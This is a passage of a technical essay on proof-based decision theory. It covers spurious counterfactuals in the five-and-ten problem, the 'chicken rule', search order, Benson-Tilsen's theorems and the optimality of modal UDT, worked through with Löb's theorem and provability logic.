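The five-and-ten universe has two actions, a5 and a10, with true utilities 5 and 10. The possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. If a5 is action 1 and a10 is action 2, the agent breaks ties in favor of a10, or in favor of a5 if the designer swaps the numbers. In the table, an asterisk marks a stored utility that comes from a spurious counterfactual.

| Wins ties | First on a5's list | First on a10's list | Stored for a5 | Stored for a10 | Action taken |
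|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a10 | 10 | 10 | 10* | 10 | a10 |
| a10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0* | a5 |
| a10 | 0 | 0 | 0* | 10 | a10 |
| a5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0* | a5 |
| a5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | a10 |

One can check every row without the theorem.

**Both lists start at 10, and a10 wins ties.** PA proves that the first question about a10 gets a yes, because a10 yields 10. The agent can't store more than 10 for a5, so PA proves, without needing Löb's theorem, that the agent takes a10. PA therefore also proves that the agent does not take a5, which makes "if I take a5, I get 10" a theorem. The agent stores 10 for both actions and takes a10, which wins ties.

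When a5's list starts at 5 and a10's starts at 0, the result is the original five-and-ten failure. If A ≠ a10 is provable, the agent stores 0 for a10 and 5 for a5, so it takes a5, which makes A ≠ a10 true. By Löb's theorem, A ≠ a10 is therefore provable, and the agent takes a5.

**Both lists start at 0, and a10 wins ties.** The argument that ruled out a10 in the previous case no longer works. If A ≠ a10 is provable, the agent stores 0 for a10 and either 0 or 5 for a5, and if it stores 0 for a5, a10 wins the tie. The corresponding argument does rule out a5. If A ≠ a5 is provable, the agent stores 0 for a5 and either 0 or 10 for a10, so a10 wins in either case. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ a5, and the agent takes a10.

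This agent ends up with the 10, but it has wrongly stored 0 for the other action, which is worth 5. Demski and Garrabrant describe a person in a similar position, who is sure to take the ten-dollar bill and thinks "I'd have to be blind" to take the five. The prediction is absurd but harmless, because it only makes the worse option look bad.

**Both lists start at 0, and a5 wins ties.** Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take a10. Then the agent stores 0 for a10 and either 0 or 5 for a5, so it takes a5 either way. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ a10, so the agent takes a5. Only the numbering of the actions has changed from the previous case.

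**Both lists start at 10, and a5 wins ties.** If PA proved that the agent does not take a5, the agent would store 10 for a5. It could store at most 10 for a10, so it would take a5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA therefore has no such proof, and the agent stores the true utilities and takes a10. PA can't prove which action the agent takes, because a proof that it takes a10 would also prove that it doesn't take a5.

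With three possible utilities, there are nine ways to choose the first entry in each action's list. The agent takes a5 in two of the nine if a10 wins ties, and in five if a5 wins ties. It never takes a5 when a10's list starts at 10. Starting a5's list at 10 does not prevent it from taking a5 if a10's list starts at 0.

### The first entry as a threshold

A designer who doesn't know the actions' utilities has little reason to treat their lists differently. If all the lists start with the same utility m, the theorem implies that the agent takes the highest-numbered action that yields at least m. It compares the actions and takes the best one only if none yields that much.

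This is because all the first entries are now equal, so f(a) beats f(b) exactly when a has the higher number. An action therefore dominates every lower-numbered action if it yields at least m, and dominates no action otherwise.

For example, let actions 1, 2 and 3 yield 3, 9 and 7, and let every list start at 5. The agent takes action 3 and gets 7, without ever comparing 7 with 9. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take action 2, the agent would store 5 for that action. It stores 5 or 7 for action 3, and action 3 wins ties, so it would not take action 2. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take action 2. If every list started at 8 instead, only action 2 would reach the threshold, and the agent would take it.

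If every list starts with the worst possible utility, every action reaches the threshold, so the agent takes the highest-numbered action in every universe, regardless of the payoffs. This is why the agent in the table whose lists both start at 0 takes whichever action wins ties.

The numbering of actions can even decide whether an agent cooperates with an identical program in a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The two programs always make the same move, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and PA can prove both. If the lists start at 0, the agent defects against its copy when defection has the higher number and cooperates when cooperation does.

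### Starting at the top

If every list starts with the best possible utility, an action reaches the threshold only if it yields that utility. The agent takes such an action if one exists. Otherwise, it compares the true utilities and takes the best action. Either way, it gets the most utility it can in every universe that meets the assumptions, however the designer numbers the actions.

There is also a direct argument that doesn't need the theorem. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action b. Then PA also proves that if the agent takes b, it gets the best possible utility, because any conclusion follows from a false assumption. The agent stores that utility for b, so the action it takes must have the best possible utility stored too. This stored value can't be spurious, because PA would then have proved that the agent doesn't take the action it takes, which is impossible.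 The agent therefore gets the best possible outcome. If instead there is no action that PA proves the agent won't take, all the utilities it has stored are true.

Starting with the best outcome works because a spurious proof about an action makes the action look as good as the first outcome on the agent's list. If the list starts with a poor outcome, the proof gives the agent a reason to avoid the action, and avoiding it makes the proof's conclusion true. If the list starts with the best outcome, the proof gives the agent a reason to take the action, which would make the conclusion false. PA proves nothing false, so the spurious proof can't exist in that case.

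Soares and Fallenstein rely on the same argument in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. (A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose premise is logically impossible.) Their agent searches for a proof that an action yields the best outcome, trying every action before moving on to the second-best outcome, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it first searches for a proof that cooperating yields 3, then for a proof that defecting does. It finds neither. Two identical programs can never produce a 3, but that alone doesn't rule out a proof that cooperating yields 3, because PA could prove this if it could prove that the agent defects. The agent would then cooperate, however, so there is no proof that it defects. The agent moves on to the outcome 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it,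 and cooperates.

Searching from the top doesn't eliminate spurious counterfactuals. In the first row of the table, PA proves that a5 yields 10. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, again writing as cousin_it, 2017) presented an agent that collects every provable pair of action and outcome and takes the action with the best outcome. With finitely many utilities, this amounts to searching each list from the top, because the first provable utility on a descending list is the highest provable one. In the comments, Benja Fallenstein objected to a statement that spurious implications are unprovable for this agent, and gave an example like the first row of the table. Fallenstein's corrected statement was that the agent gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. The commenter orthonormal wrote that an agent has to eliminate "only the malignant"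 spurious counterfactuals.

If there is no largest utility to start each list with, Benson-Tilsen starts it with the symbol ∞, which stands for something greater than any number. The universe never returns ∞, so PA can prove "if I take a, the utility is ∞" only by proving that the agent does not take a. If PA proved this for any action, the agent would take one of the actions for which it had stored ∞, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore moves past ∞ on every list and stores only true utilities. If the utilities approach a limit without reaching it, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, the limit can replace ∞.

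### Is it the only safe order?

According to a corollary in the same paper, no other choice of first entries guarantees the best result to a designer who knows only the actions and the possible utilities. Suppose some list starts below a possible utility y. Let b be the action with the lowest first entry, counting ties by the tie rule. In some universes, another action a yields y. Both y and f(a) rank above f(b), so a dominates b and the agent doesn't take b. But in some of these universes, b yields more than y.

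The last step fails if y is the largest possible utility, so the corollary needs a small correction. Suppose there are two actions and the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. The list for action 1 starts at 10, and the list for action 2 starts at 5. To dominate action 2, action 1 has to yield more than 5, so it must yield 10, and the agent loses nothing by taking it. Action 2 can't dominate action 1, because it would have to yield more than 10. This agent therefore always gets the best available utility, even though the list for action 2 starts at the second-highest utility.

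The exception applies only to the highest-numbered action, whose list may start at the second-largest utility because that action wins ties. All the other lists must start at the largest utility. The exception does not apply if there is no largest utility.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), which announced the paper, states the corollary differently, calling playing chicken with the universe "the only way to guarantee optimal behavior" for these agents. The two versions are close because an agent that asks about ∞ first is in effect checking whether there is an action it provably avoids, and taking such an action if there is one. Abram Demski similarly commented on cousin_it's post that comparing all the provable outcomes implicitly contains a sort of chicken rule. But the corollary compares only different lists for one kind of agent. A later theorem by the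 same author showed that other agents with this kind of oracle need the rule too.

### When the universe is not transparent

The guarantee depends on PA having an honest proof for every action. PA can lack such a proof in the universe from Eisenstat's example, where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The payoff still depends only on the action, and action 1 really yields 10.

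If the agent with the lists is in this universe and both lists start at 10, what it does depends on which action wins ties. We can see this by considering what would happen if PA were inconsistent. PA would then prove everything, so the agent would store 10 for both actions and take the one that wins ties. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes that action.

Suppose action 2 wins ties. PA then proves that the agent takes action 2 if PA is inconsistent. PA therefore also proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent and the universe pays 10, so the agent stores 10 for action 1. It stores 5 for action 2, because a proof that action 2 yields 10 would let PA prove that the agent doesn't take action 2, and hence that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

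When action 1 wins ties, PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. A proof that action 1 yields 5, or that it yields 10, would therefore prove that PA is consistent, so neither proof exists. PA does prove that action 1 yields 0. To take action 1, the agent would have to store at least 5 for it, so PA would have to prove one of the two sentences just ruled out. PA would then be inconsistent, and the agent would get 0. The agent therefore stores 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and it takes action 2.

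Both agents look for the highest outcome first, yet one gets 10 and the other gets 5. Transparency depends on the agent as well as on the universe program. PA contains a genuine proof about action 1 when ties are broken in favor of action 2, but not when they are broken in favor of action 1.

The protection also disappears if the agent applies its search to another program. For example, the search may recommend Med for the program that always returns Low. Soares and Fallenstein find this failure troubling. An agent would refute a harmful spurious proof about itself by acting on it, but its actions can't change what the Low program returns, so they can't refute a spurious proof about that program.

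## Adding a rule that defies any proof about one's own action

An agent that searches from the best outcome down avoids harmful spurious counterfactuals only because of that order. The agent that Slepnev and Nesov published in 2011 gets the same protection from the chicken rule, which it applies before it considers any outcome, so its designer can list the utilities in any order.

In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Vladimir Nesov dated the rule to April 2011, when he put it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He later noticed that it gives a much cleaner result when the agent has an oracle. The rule is also called the diagonal rule, after a classic argument in computability theory that Nesov (2012) retells in terms of agents and predictors in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. If some program could predict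 whether any given program ever halts, one could write a program that computes the prediction about itself and does the opposite, so no such predictor exists. The chicken rule applies this argument to the agent's own proof system.

### The 2011 agent

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() != a": return a
    for each action a:
        find some u such that PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u"
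        if there is none: break down and cry
    return the action with the largest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is again taking only the second box, and action 2 is taking both. Two lemmas show that the agent takes action 1.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and that action 2 yields 1,000. Both proofs use only the code of the universe program.

**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved that action 1 yields 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would refute A = 1, because the universe returns only one number. The chicken rule would then make the agent take an action that PA had proved it doesn't take. But PA proves only true statements, so it has no proof that action 1 yields 42. The same argument applies to every other wrong utility.

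The agent therefore finds exactly 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and it takes only the second box.

Slepnev first wrote that a violation of Lemma 2 would make PA inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make PA unsound, meaning that PA would prove something false. The difference comes from the order of the checks. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the first action on the list, it could also prove that the agent does take it, which is a contradiction. If PA refuted only the second action, reaching a contradiction would also require proving that the oracle answered no about the first, and PA can't prove that anything is unprovable.

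For the same reason, PA can't prove Lemma 2. Another reader asked why the chicken rule doesn't make the agent take action 2, since the argument above shows that it takes action 1 and therefore doesn't take action 2. Only a proof in PA triggers the rule, and the argument relies on PA being sound, which takes a stronger theory such as ZFC to prove. An agent that used ZFC would also take one box, but proving this would require assuming that ZFC is sound.

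### Why the remaining order no longer matters

Once the agent has passed the chicken rule, the oracle says yes to exactly one utility for each action, provided the universe is transparent, so the agent finds the same utility whatever order it checks them in. In the five-and-ten universe, the earlier oracle agent took 5 when its lists started with utility 5 for action 5 and utility 0 for action 10. With the chicken rule added, the oracle says no to utility 0 for action 10, so the agent moves on to utility 10 and takes action 10.

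The order in which the agent checks its actions for refutations also makes no difference, because no refutation exists. Nobody could mislead this agent by padding some proofs with extra lines, since the oracle reports only whether a proof exists.

The rule doesn't guarantee that every action has a provable utility. If one has none, the agent stops without choosing, described in the pseudocode as breaking down and crying "because the universe is unfair". Slepnev intended this to happen roughly when a problem is not "fair". In a fair problem, the payoff depends only on the action, so a universe that rewards agents for having a particular source code is unfair. He admitted that he had no strong argument for drawing the line there, and that it is easy to write a universe that makes the agent break down.

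A reader suggested assigning a utility of 0 to any action whose utility can't be proved, so that the agent could still choose. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he didn't want to call the resulting choice optimal. Universes with unprovable payoffs often come from games between different agents, and he had no good solution for such games.

Another reader proposed dropping the chicken rule and letting the agent pick the best action among those PA doesn't refute. Nesov objected that such an agent tries to predict its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding what to do. The five-and-ten problem supports his objection. The new agent needs a fallback in case PA refutes both actions. Suppose the fallback is to take 5. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10, the agent takes 5, either as the only action left or as the fallback. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that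 the agent doesn't take 10. The agent then takes 5, however much the other action pays.

### Defying proofs without an oracle

An ordinary program can apply the chicken rule only to proofs up to some length. Nesov shows how long the search must be if the designer knows a length L within which every action has a genuine proof of its utility. If a spurious proof of at most L symbols gave an action a different utility, combining it with the genuine proof would refute the action in slightly more than 2L symbols. The agent therefore first searches a little beyond 2L for refutations and defies any it finds. Because PA is sound, the search finds none, and the agent can trust every proof of up to L symbols.

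A commenter noticed a possible circularity. The limit on the first search is part of the agent's code, so raising it may lengthen the proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. Nesov accepted that this could happen in some designs. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the genuine proofs never refer to the agent's code. The agent without proof limits, which Slepnev published the same month, doesn't need to know L because it sets its own limit from the proofs it finds.

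The agent can also run both searches together, going through all proofs in order of length for each action. It stops at the first proof that gives the action a utility, but if it finds a refutation of the action first, it takes the action immediately. No refutation can then be shorter than the proof the agent relies on, so that proof can't have started by refuting the action. This version only requires PA to be consistent. If the agent acted against a refutation, its run would be finite, so tracing it would give a PA proof that the agent took the action, which contradicts the refutation.

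The protection is weaker, though. A spurious proof might reach its conclusion by some shortcut and be shorter than any refutation, so the agent would stop too soon. Extending the search for refutations by a hundred symbols helps only if that is enough to find one, and the length of the refutation depends on the genuine proof. Slepnev chose an exponential margin for this situation.

Agents with finite proof searches can also work without the rule. The agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* looks for proofs of lower bounds of the form "if I take a, the utility is at least u", and after a fixed time takes the action with the highest proven bound. As with the 2010 agent, the bound for the action it takes must be true, so spurious proofs can't mislead it if it has enough time.

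This agent also needs its time limit. Suppose it could instead use an idealized device to check all provable bounds at once, and returned an error if there was no highest one. If PA proved that the agent returns an error, it would also prove that the agent takes none of its actions, and so would prove every bound for each action. There would then be no highest bound, and the agent would return an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent returns an error, and the agent does so in every universe. The chicken rule is one way to prevent this.

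### Every optimal agent of this kind needs the rule

A theorem by Benson-Tilsen from November 2014 shows that an agent with an oracle can't replace the rule with a cleverer way of asking questions. It supersedes the search-order theorem, also by Benson-Tilsen, and covers any agent that learns about its universe only by asking whether PA proves sentences of the form A = a → U = u. The universe must again be transparent, so that every action has at least one provable utility.

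Under these conditions, the oracle answers yes to exactly one utility for a given action, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take that action, in which case it answers yes to every utility. A *consequence profile* lists, for each action, either the single provable utility or the word "all". The profile contains everything the agent can learn, so one can describe the agent by the action it returns for each profile. The theorem assumes that the agent returns an action for every profile, including profiles that never occur.

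To find out what the agent does, we start with the profile in which every entry is "all" and see which action the agent returns. We then replace the entry for that action with its provable utility and see what the agent returns now. We repeat this until the agent returns an action it has already returned. The theorem is that the agent really takes this action, and that the profile reached at that point describes the oracle's actual answers.

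The procedure starts with "all" everywhere because the oracle would return "all" for every query if PA were inconsistent. Suppose the agent takes action 1 given these answers. PA can prove from the code that if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1. A proof that the agent doesn't take action 1 would therefore also prove that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove that only if it is inconsistent. Returning an action in the first row therefore protects it from refutation. The later rows extend this protection to other actions, one at a time.

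For example, let actions 1, 2 and 3 yield 3, 9 and 7. The table shows the relevant profiles and what agents X, Y and Z return for them. A dash means the procedure has already ended for that agent.

| Entry for action 1 | Entry for action 2 | Entry for action 3 | X returns | Y returns | Z returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | all | all | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | all | 3 | – | 2 |
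| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | – | – |

X plays chicken against actions 1, 2 and 3, in that order. After that, it doesn't return an action until it has all three utilities. It then picks the best action, which is 2, and gets 9.

Y takes action 1 if PA proves that it won't, but it has no such rule for actions 2 and 3. Suppose PA proves that Y takes neither 2 nor 3. The oracle then answers yes to every query about those two actions, which puts Y in one of the first two rows, and both return action 1. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that Y takes neither 2 nor 3. Y therefore takes action 1 and gets a payoff of 3. This argument doesn't use the payoffs of the other actions.

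Z takes action 2 and gets 9. This is the best result available, but only by luck, because Z never defies a refutation of action 3. Suppose PA proves that Z doesn't take action 3. If PA also refuted action 1, PA would be inconsistent, and Z would be in the first row and return 1. Otherwise Z is in the second or third row and returns 2. Either way Z doesn't take action 3, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that it doesn't. If action 3 gave 20, Z would still take action 2 and get 9.

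The same change works against any agent that repeats itself before it has returned every action. At least one action is still marked "all" when the procedure ends, and its real utility hasn't influenced any row. The agent therefore won't take that action even if its utility is raised above all the others. So an agent that does as well as possible in every universe that just looks up the action in a table of payoffs, with no upper limit on the payoffs, must play chicken against every action and then take the best. Best-first search meets this requirement implicitly.

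The designer can still choose only the order in which the agent defies refutations. The first action to defy is the same in every universe, but the second may depend on the utility the first yields, the third on both earlier utilities, and so on. For instance, X could go on to action 2 if action 1 yields less than 5 and to action 3 otherwise. The order doesn't change how much utility the agent gets in a transparent universe.

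The theorem does not cover agents with other sources of information. A program that could read the payoff table directly would need neither proofs nor the chicken rule. It also leaves open whether an agent could do well while failing to halt on some of the profiles that never occur. The theorem's most serious restriction is transparency, which can fail if the universe contains a second agent with an oracle.

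### When the order of defiance matters

Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Both run the 2011 program. If they are exact copies, PA proves that they act alike, and both cooperate. In a second case, they differ only in which action they check first. The first agent looks for a refutation of cooperating before a refutation of defecting, and the second agent does the reverse.

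If PA were inconsistent, it would refute every action, so the first agent would cooperate and the second would defect. PA can prove this from their code. A statement that would be false in that case is therefore unprovable, since a proof of it would also prove that PA is consistent. This rules out cooperation for both agents:

- In the inconsistent case, the first agent cooperates and gets 0. So 0 is the only utility that PA could prove for its cooperating, and defecting always pays at least 1.
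- In the same case, the second agent defects and gets 3. So 3 is the only utility that PA could prove for its defecting, and cooperating never pays more than 2.

Working through the remaining cases shows that PA does not prove any utility for either agent's defecting, so both agents break down. The near-copies no longer cooperate because of the order of two checks, even though neither check ever succeeds.

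One proposed repair is for each agent to go through the theorems of PA and, when it first finds one stating that it won't take some action, take that action. The actions then need no separate ordering. But if the agents list the theorems in different orders, they need a proof that the first such theorems they find would concern the same action, or the problem returns. Any design of this kind has to do something when everything is provable, and PA can never rule out that case.

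In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev said that for agents with an oracle, the prisoner's dilemma is trivial between identical programs and moderately difficult between different ones. For players with different payoffs, he wrote, "we have no foothold at all".

### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He tentatively defended it on the grounds that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have no alternative. He took this as a reason to study agents that don't know all those consequences.

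With this rule, the agent can't prove within PA, before deciding, which action it will take. It can still read its own code and prove what follows from each action, and anyone who assumes that PA is sound can still predict the agent's action. Nesov pointed out that replacing the agent with an equivalent program whose output PA can't determine could have much the same effect. To do that from outside, however, one would first have to find every copy of the agent in the universe.

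The loss can still hurt the agent if it learns about itself from experience. A reader brought up Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whom a driver will take to town only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him on arrival. Suppose the traveller is an agent with the chicken rule that adds "I am in town" and "the driver is never wrong" to its axioms. It can then prove that it pays and hence that it doesn't refuse, so the rule makes it refuse. A driver who foresees this leaves it in the desert. An updateless agent can avoid this by choosing a policy for the whole situation in advance, without taking its arrival in town as an axiom.

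Nesov separates unconditional predictions, such as "the agent cooperates", from conditional ones, such as "if the agent cooperates, so does its opponent". The chicken rule removes unconditional predictions, but cooperation needs only conditional ones. He suggests that controlling an event may mean keeping it predictable only conditionally, and that an agent might therefore extend the rule to events other than its own action.

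Nesov's test case was Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can simulate a weaker predictor. Here the predictor fills the second box only if it proves that the agent takes one box. The agent searches briefly for a proof that the predictor will fill the box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. This should keep the agent from learning the prediction too early, and might keep the agent simple enough for the predictor to follow. Wei Dai objected that the agent would find such a proof, because a simulation of the predictor is a proof of what the predictor does. Nesov answered that the agent is meant to decide long before it could finish the simulation. He left open the problem of proving that the agent and predictor would succeed. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov had no complete algorithm.

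The rule is harder to state for agents that work with probabilities. For them, a spurious counterfactual becomes an attempt to condition on an event of probability zero. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. But Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every positive real number. The agent would then still be almost certain that it won't take the action.

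Random errors don't solve the problem either, unless all copies of the agent make the same ones. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem each of the two calls to the agent has a small, independent probability p of returning the result of a coin flip. Otherwise the agent takes both boxes. If the call that picks the boxes returns "one box", the call that fills them does so only with probability p/2. Taking one box is worth p/2 × 1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, so the agent keeps taking both. If the calls shared their randomness, taking one box would be worth 1,000,000. Slepnev thought shared randomness was unrealistic in problems such as the prisoner's dilemma.

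Benson-Tilsen also says it is unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. Deleting the rule can do harm even though it never fires. In the five-and-ten universe, a successor without the rule and with badly ordered lists takes 5, and PA can prove that it does. PA can't prove that a successor with the rule takes 10, because it would then also prove that the successor doesn't take 5, and the rule would make the successor take 5. If a program simply returns 10 without deliberating, PA can prove in one line that it takes 10.

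## Choosing which action to try first and what to do without a proof

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule. It gets the same protection by checking the best outcome first, and it acts on the first proof it finds:

```
def A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u":
                return a
    return the default action
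```

The designer still has to choose the action order, which matters if the agent can prove the same outcome for several actions, and the default action, which matters if it can't prove any outcome for any action.

Published versions of the agent set the default action in different ways, with little explanation of the choice. Soares and Fallenstein use the first action in alphabetical order. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses the last action in its two-action example and the first action in its general version. Slepnev's definition, which the tutorial restates, allows any action as the default.

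For a large class of problems, a theorem shows that an agent with strong enough axioms never needs its default action and uses the action order only to break ties, so the choice of default and order is unimportant. With weaker axioms, either the default or the order can determine whether the agent gets the best outcome or the worst.

### From program to formula

The agent is called "modal" because one can describe it in provability logic, a modal logic that adds the box to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". As *A primer on provability logic* explains, this logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. A short proof in provability logic can therefore replace an argument about source code.

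The tutorial starts with a universe that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that only looks for the 10:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10": return 1
    if PA proves "A() == 2 implies U() == 10": return 2
    return 2
```

Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the universe returns 10". The agent takes action 1 exactly when its first search succeeds, so

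a ↔ □(a → u).

The second search doesn't appear in the formula because the agent takes action 2 whether that search succeeds or fails. The universe returns 10 exactly when the agent takes action 1, so u ↔ a. Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the right-hand side is true, and the agent takes action 1.

Changing the action order or the default changes the formula:

| Action tried first | Default | Formula for a |
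|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | □(a → u) |
| 1 | 1 | □(a → u) ∨ ¬□(¬a → u) |
| 2 | 2 | □(a → u) ∧ ¬□(¬a → u) |
| 2 | 1 | ¬□(¬a → u) |

All four agents take action 1 in this universe, but PA can prove this only for the two that try action 1 first. For the other two, ¬a → u becomes ¬a → a, which is equivalent to a, so the formula reduces to a ↔ ¬□a. The statement a is therefore Gödel's sentence, which is true exactly if PA doesn't prove it, and PA proves that it is equivalent to PA's consistency. The action order doesn't change the outcome these agents get, but it would matter to a predictor that relies on proofs.

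These formulas determine an action even though a appears on both sides, because every a on the right of the agent's formula is inside a box. Provability logic guarantees that an equation of this kind has a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Without the boxes, this can fail. For example, a ↔ ¬a has no solution, and a ↔ a has two. The agent's formula has this form because the agent only proves things about the universe and never runs it. (If each ran the other, neither would finish.) The universe can run the agent, so its formula may include the agent's action outside a box.

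For any number of actions and outcomes, let Aᵢ mean that the agent takes action i, and let Uⱼ mean that outcome j occurs, with outcome 1 the best. The agent checks the pairs (j, i) in order, trying every action for outcome 1 before it moves on to outcome 2. It takes action i because of a proof exactly when, for some outcome j,

□(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) for every pair (l, k) that comes before (j, i).

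The formula depends on the action order only through the words "comes before". The formula for the default action has one extra alternative, that ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) holds for every pair (l, k).

### The optimality theorem

A decision problem is a universe program with a slot for an agent. It is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action in it get the same outcome. Every universe that runs the agent and determines the outcome from its action alone has this property, including Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a copy of the agent.

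A universe that gives the agent 10 if PA *proves* that the agent takes action 1 is not extensional. For example, one program might always take action 1, while another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the first program, so only the first receives the 10.

In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA + φ instead of PA. PA + φ proves a sentence S exactly when PA proves φ → S, so the only change to the agent's formula is that each □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) becomes □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)).

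"Best" here is relative to other agents in the same universe. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, the three also considered asking whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. They chose to compare different agents because that seemed easier to reason about, and to their surprise they soon had a proof. Their first version was for agents with a limit on proof length. The version for modal UDT follows.

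In an extensional problem, every agent that takes action i gets the same outcome f(i). Let φ be the complete list of these outcomes: "a program that always takes action 1 gets f(1), a program that always takes action 2 gets f(2)", and so on. Let j be the best outcome on the list, and let i be the first action in the agent's order that yields j.

1. PA + φ proves "if the agent takes i, it gets j". If the agent takes i, it does the same as a program that always takes i. The problem is provably extensional, so both get the same outcome, and φ gives that outcome as j.
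2. The agent therefore stops at the pair (j, i) at the latest. Suppose it stops earlier, at a pair (l, k). It then takes action k, and because PA + φ proves only truths, it gets outcome l.
3. If l were better than j, some action would yield more than the best outcome on the list, which is impossible.
4. If l is the same outcome as j, then k comes before i in the action order and also yields j. But i was the first action that does.
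5. The agent therefore stops at (j, i), takes i and gets j.

The action order affects only which of several equally good actions the agent takes. The default has no effect, because the proof in step 1 always exists. Benson-Tilsen's theorems about search order and the chicken rule assumed a transparent universe, where PA proves the payoff of every action. Here φ supplies that information, so the theorem also covers extensional universes in which PA alone can't prove the payoffs.

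But someone who could write down φ would already know which action is best. The theorem guarantees that a suitable axiom exists for each problem, but doesn't help a designer find one for an unsolved problem. Two later improvements reduce how much the designer has to know.

### How strong the axioms must be

Paul Christiano suggested comparing modal UDT with one rival at a time. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves the stronger theorem, which covers any rival that a modal formula can also describe. If the agent's axioms are true and prove what the rival does and what it gets, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival.

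For example, suppose the axioms prove that the rival takes action 3 and gets 7. Because the problem is provably extensional, they also prove that modal UDT would get 7 by taking action 3. So the search stops at the pair of action 3 and outcome 7 or at an earlier pair, and any earlier pair has an outcome at least as good. The agent doesn't need to know the outcomes of the other actions.

In a comment on that post, a reader passed on a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff that removes the need for special axioms for each problem. Write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. The axiom ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, ¬□□⊥ means that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on. All these axioms are true, and each implies the ones before it. Any given modal formula without variables can be proved or refuted from ¬□ⁿ⊥ if n is large enough, a result included in George Boolos's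 textbook on provability logic. The list of outcomes φ is a true formula of this kind, so ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves it for some n, and the designer only has to choose that number. According to a further comment, Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

If n is too small, the action order can decide what the agent gets, as in this universe:

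```
def U():
    if PA is consistent:
        return 10 if A() == 1 else 0
    return 0 if A() == 1 else 10
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 pays 10. Suppose the agent searches plain PA and tries action 1 first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's first question would get a yes and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA can verify this from the code, with two consequences:

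- PA doesn't prove that action 1 yields 10, because such a proof would also prove that PA is consistent.
- PA does prove that action 2 yields 0. If the agent takes action 2, PA must be consistent, and in that case action 2 pays 0.

There is also no proof that action 2 yields 10 or that action 1 yields 0, because the agent would act on such a proof and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore acts on the only proof it has, takes action 2 and gets 0.

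If the agent tries action 2 first instead, PA proves that the agent would take action 2 if PA were inconsistent. Taking action 1 therefore implies that PA is consistent, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Neither agent uses its default. With the axiom ¬□⊥, both would get 10.

The default decides if the universe is one step harder. Replace the condition "PA is consistent" with "PA does not prove its own inconsistency", which is also true, so that action 1 still pays 10. An agent that searches plain PA and tries action 1 first now finds no proof at all:

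1. PA doesn't prove that action 1 yields 10. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0, so the proof would again show that PA is consistent.
2. PA doesn't prove that action 2 yields 10 or that action 1 yields 0, because the agent would act on the proof and make it false.
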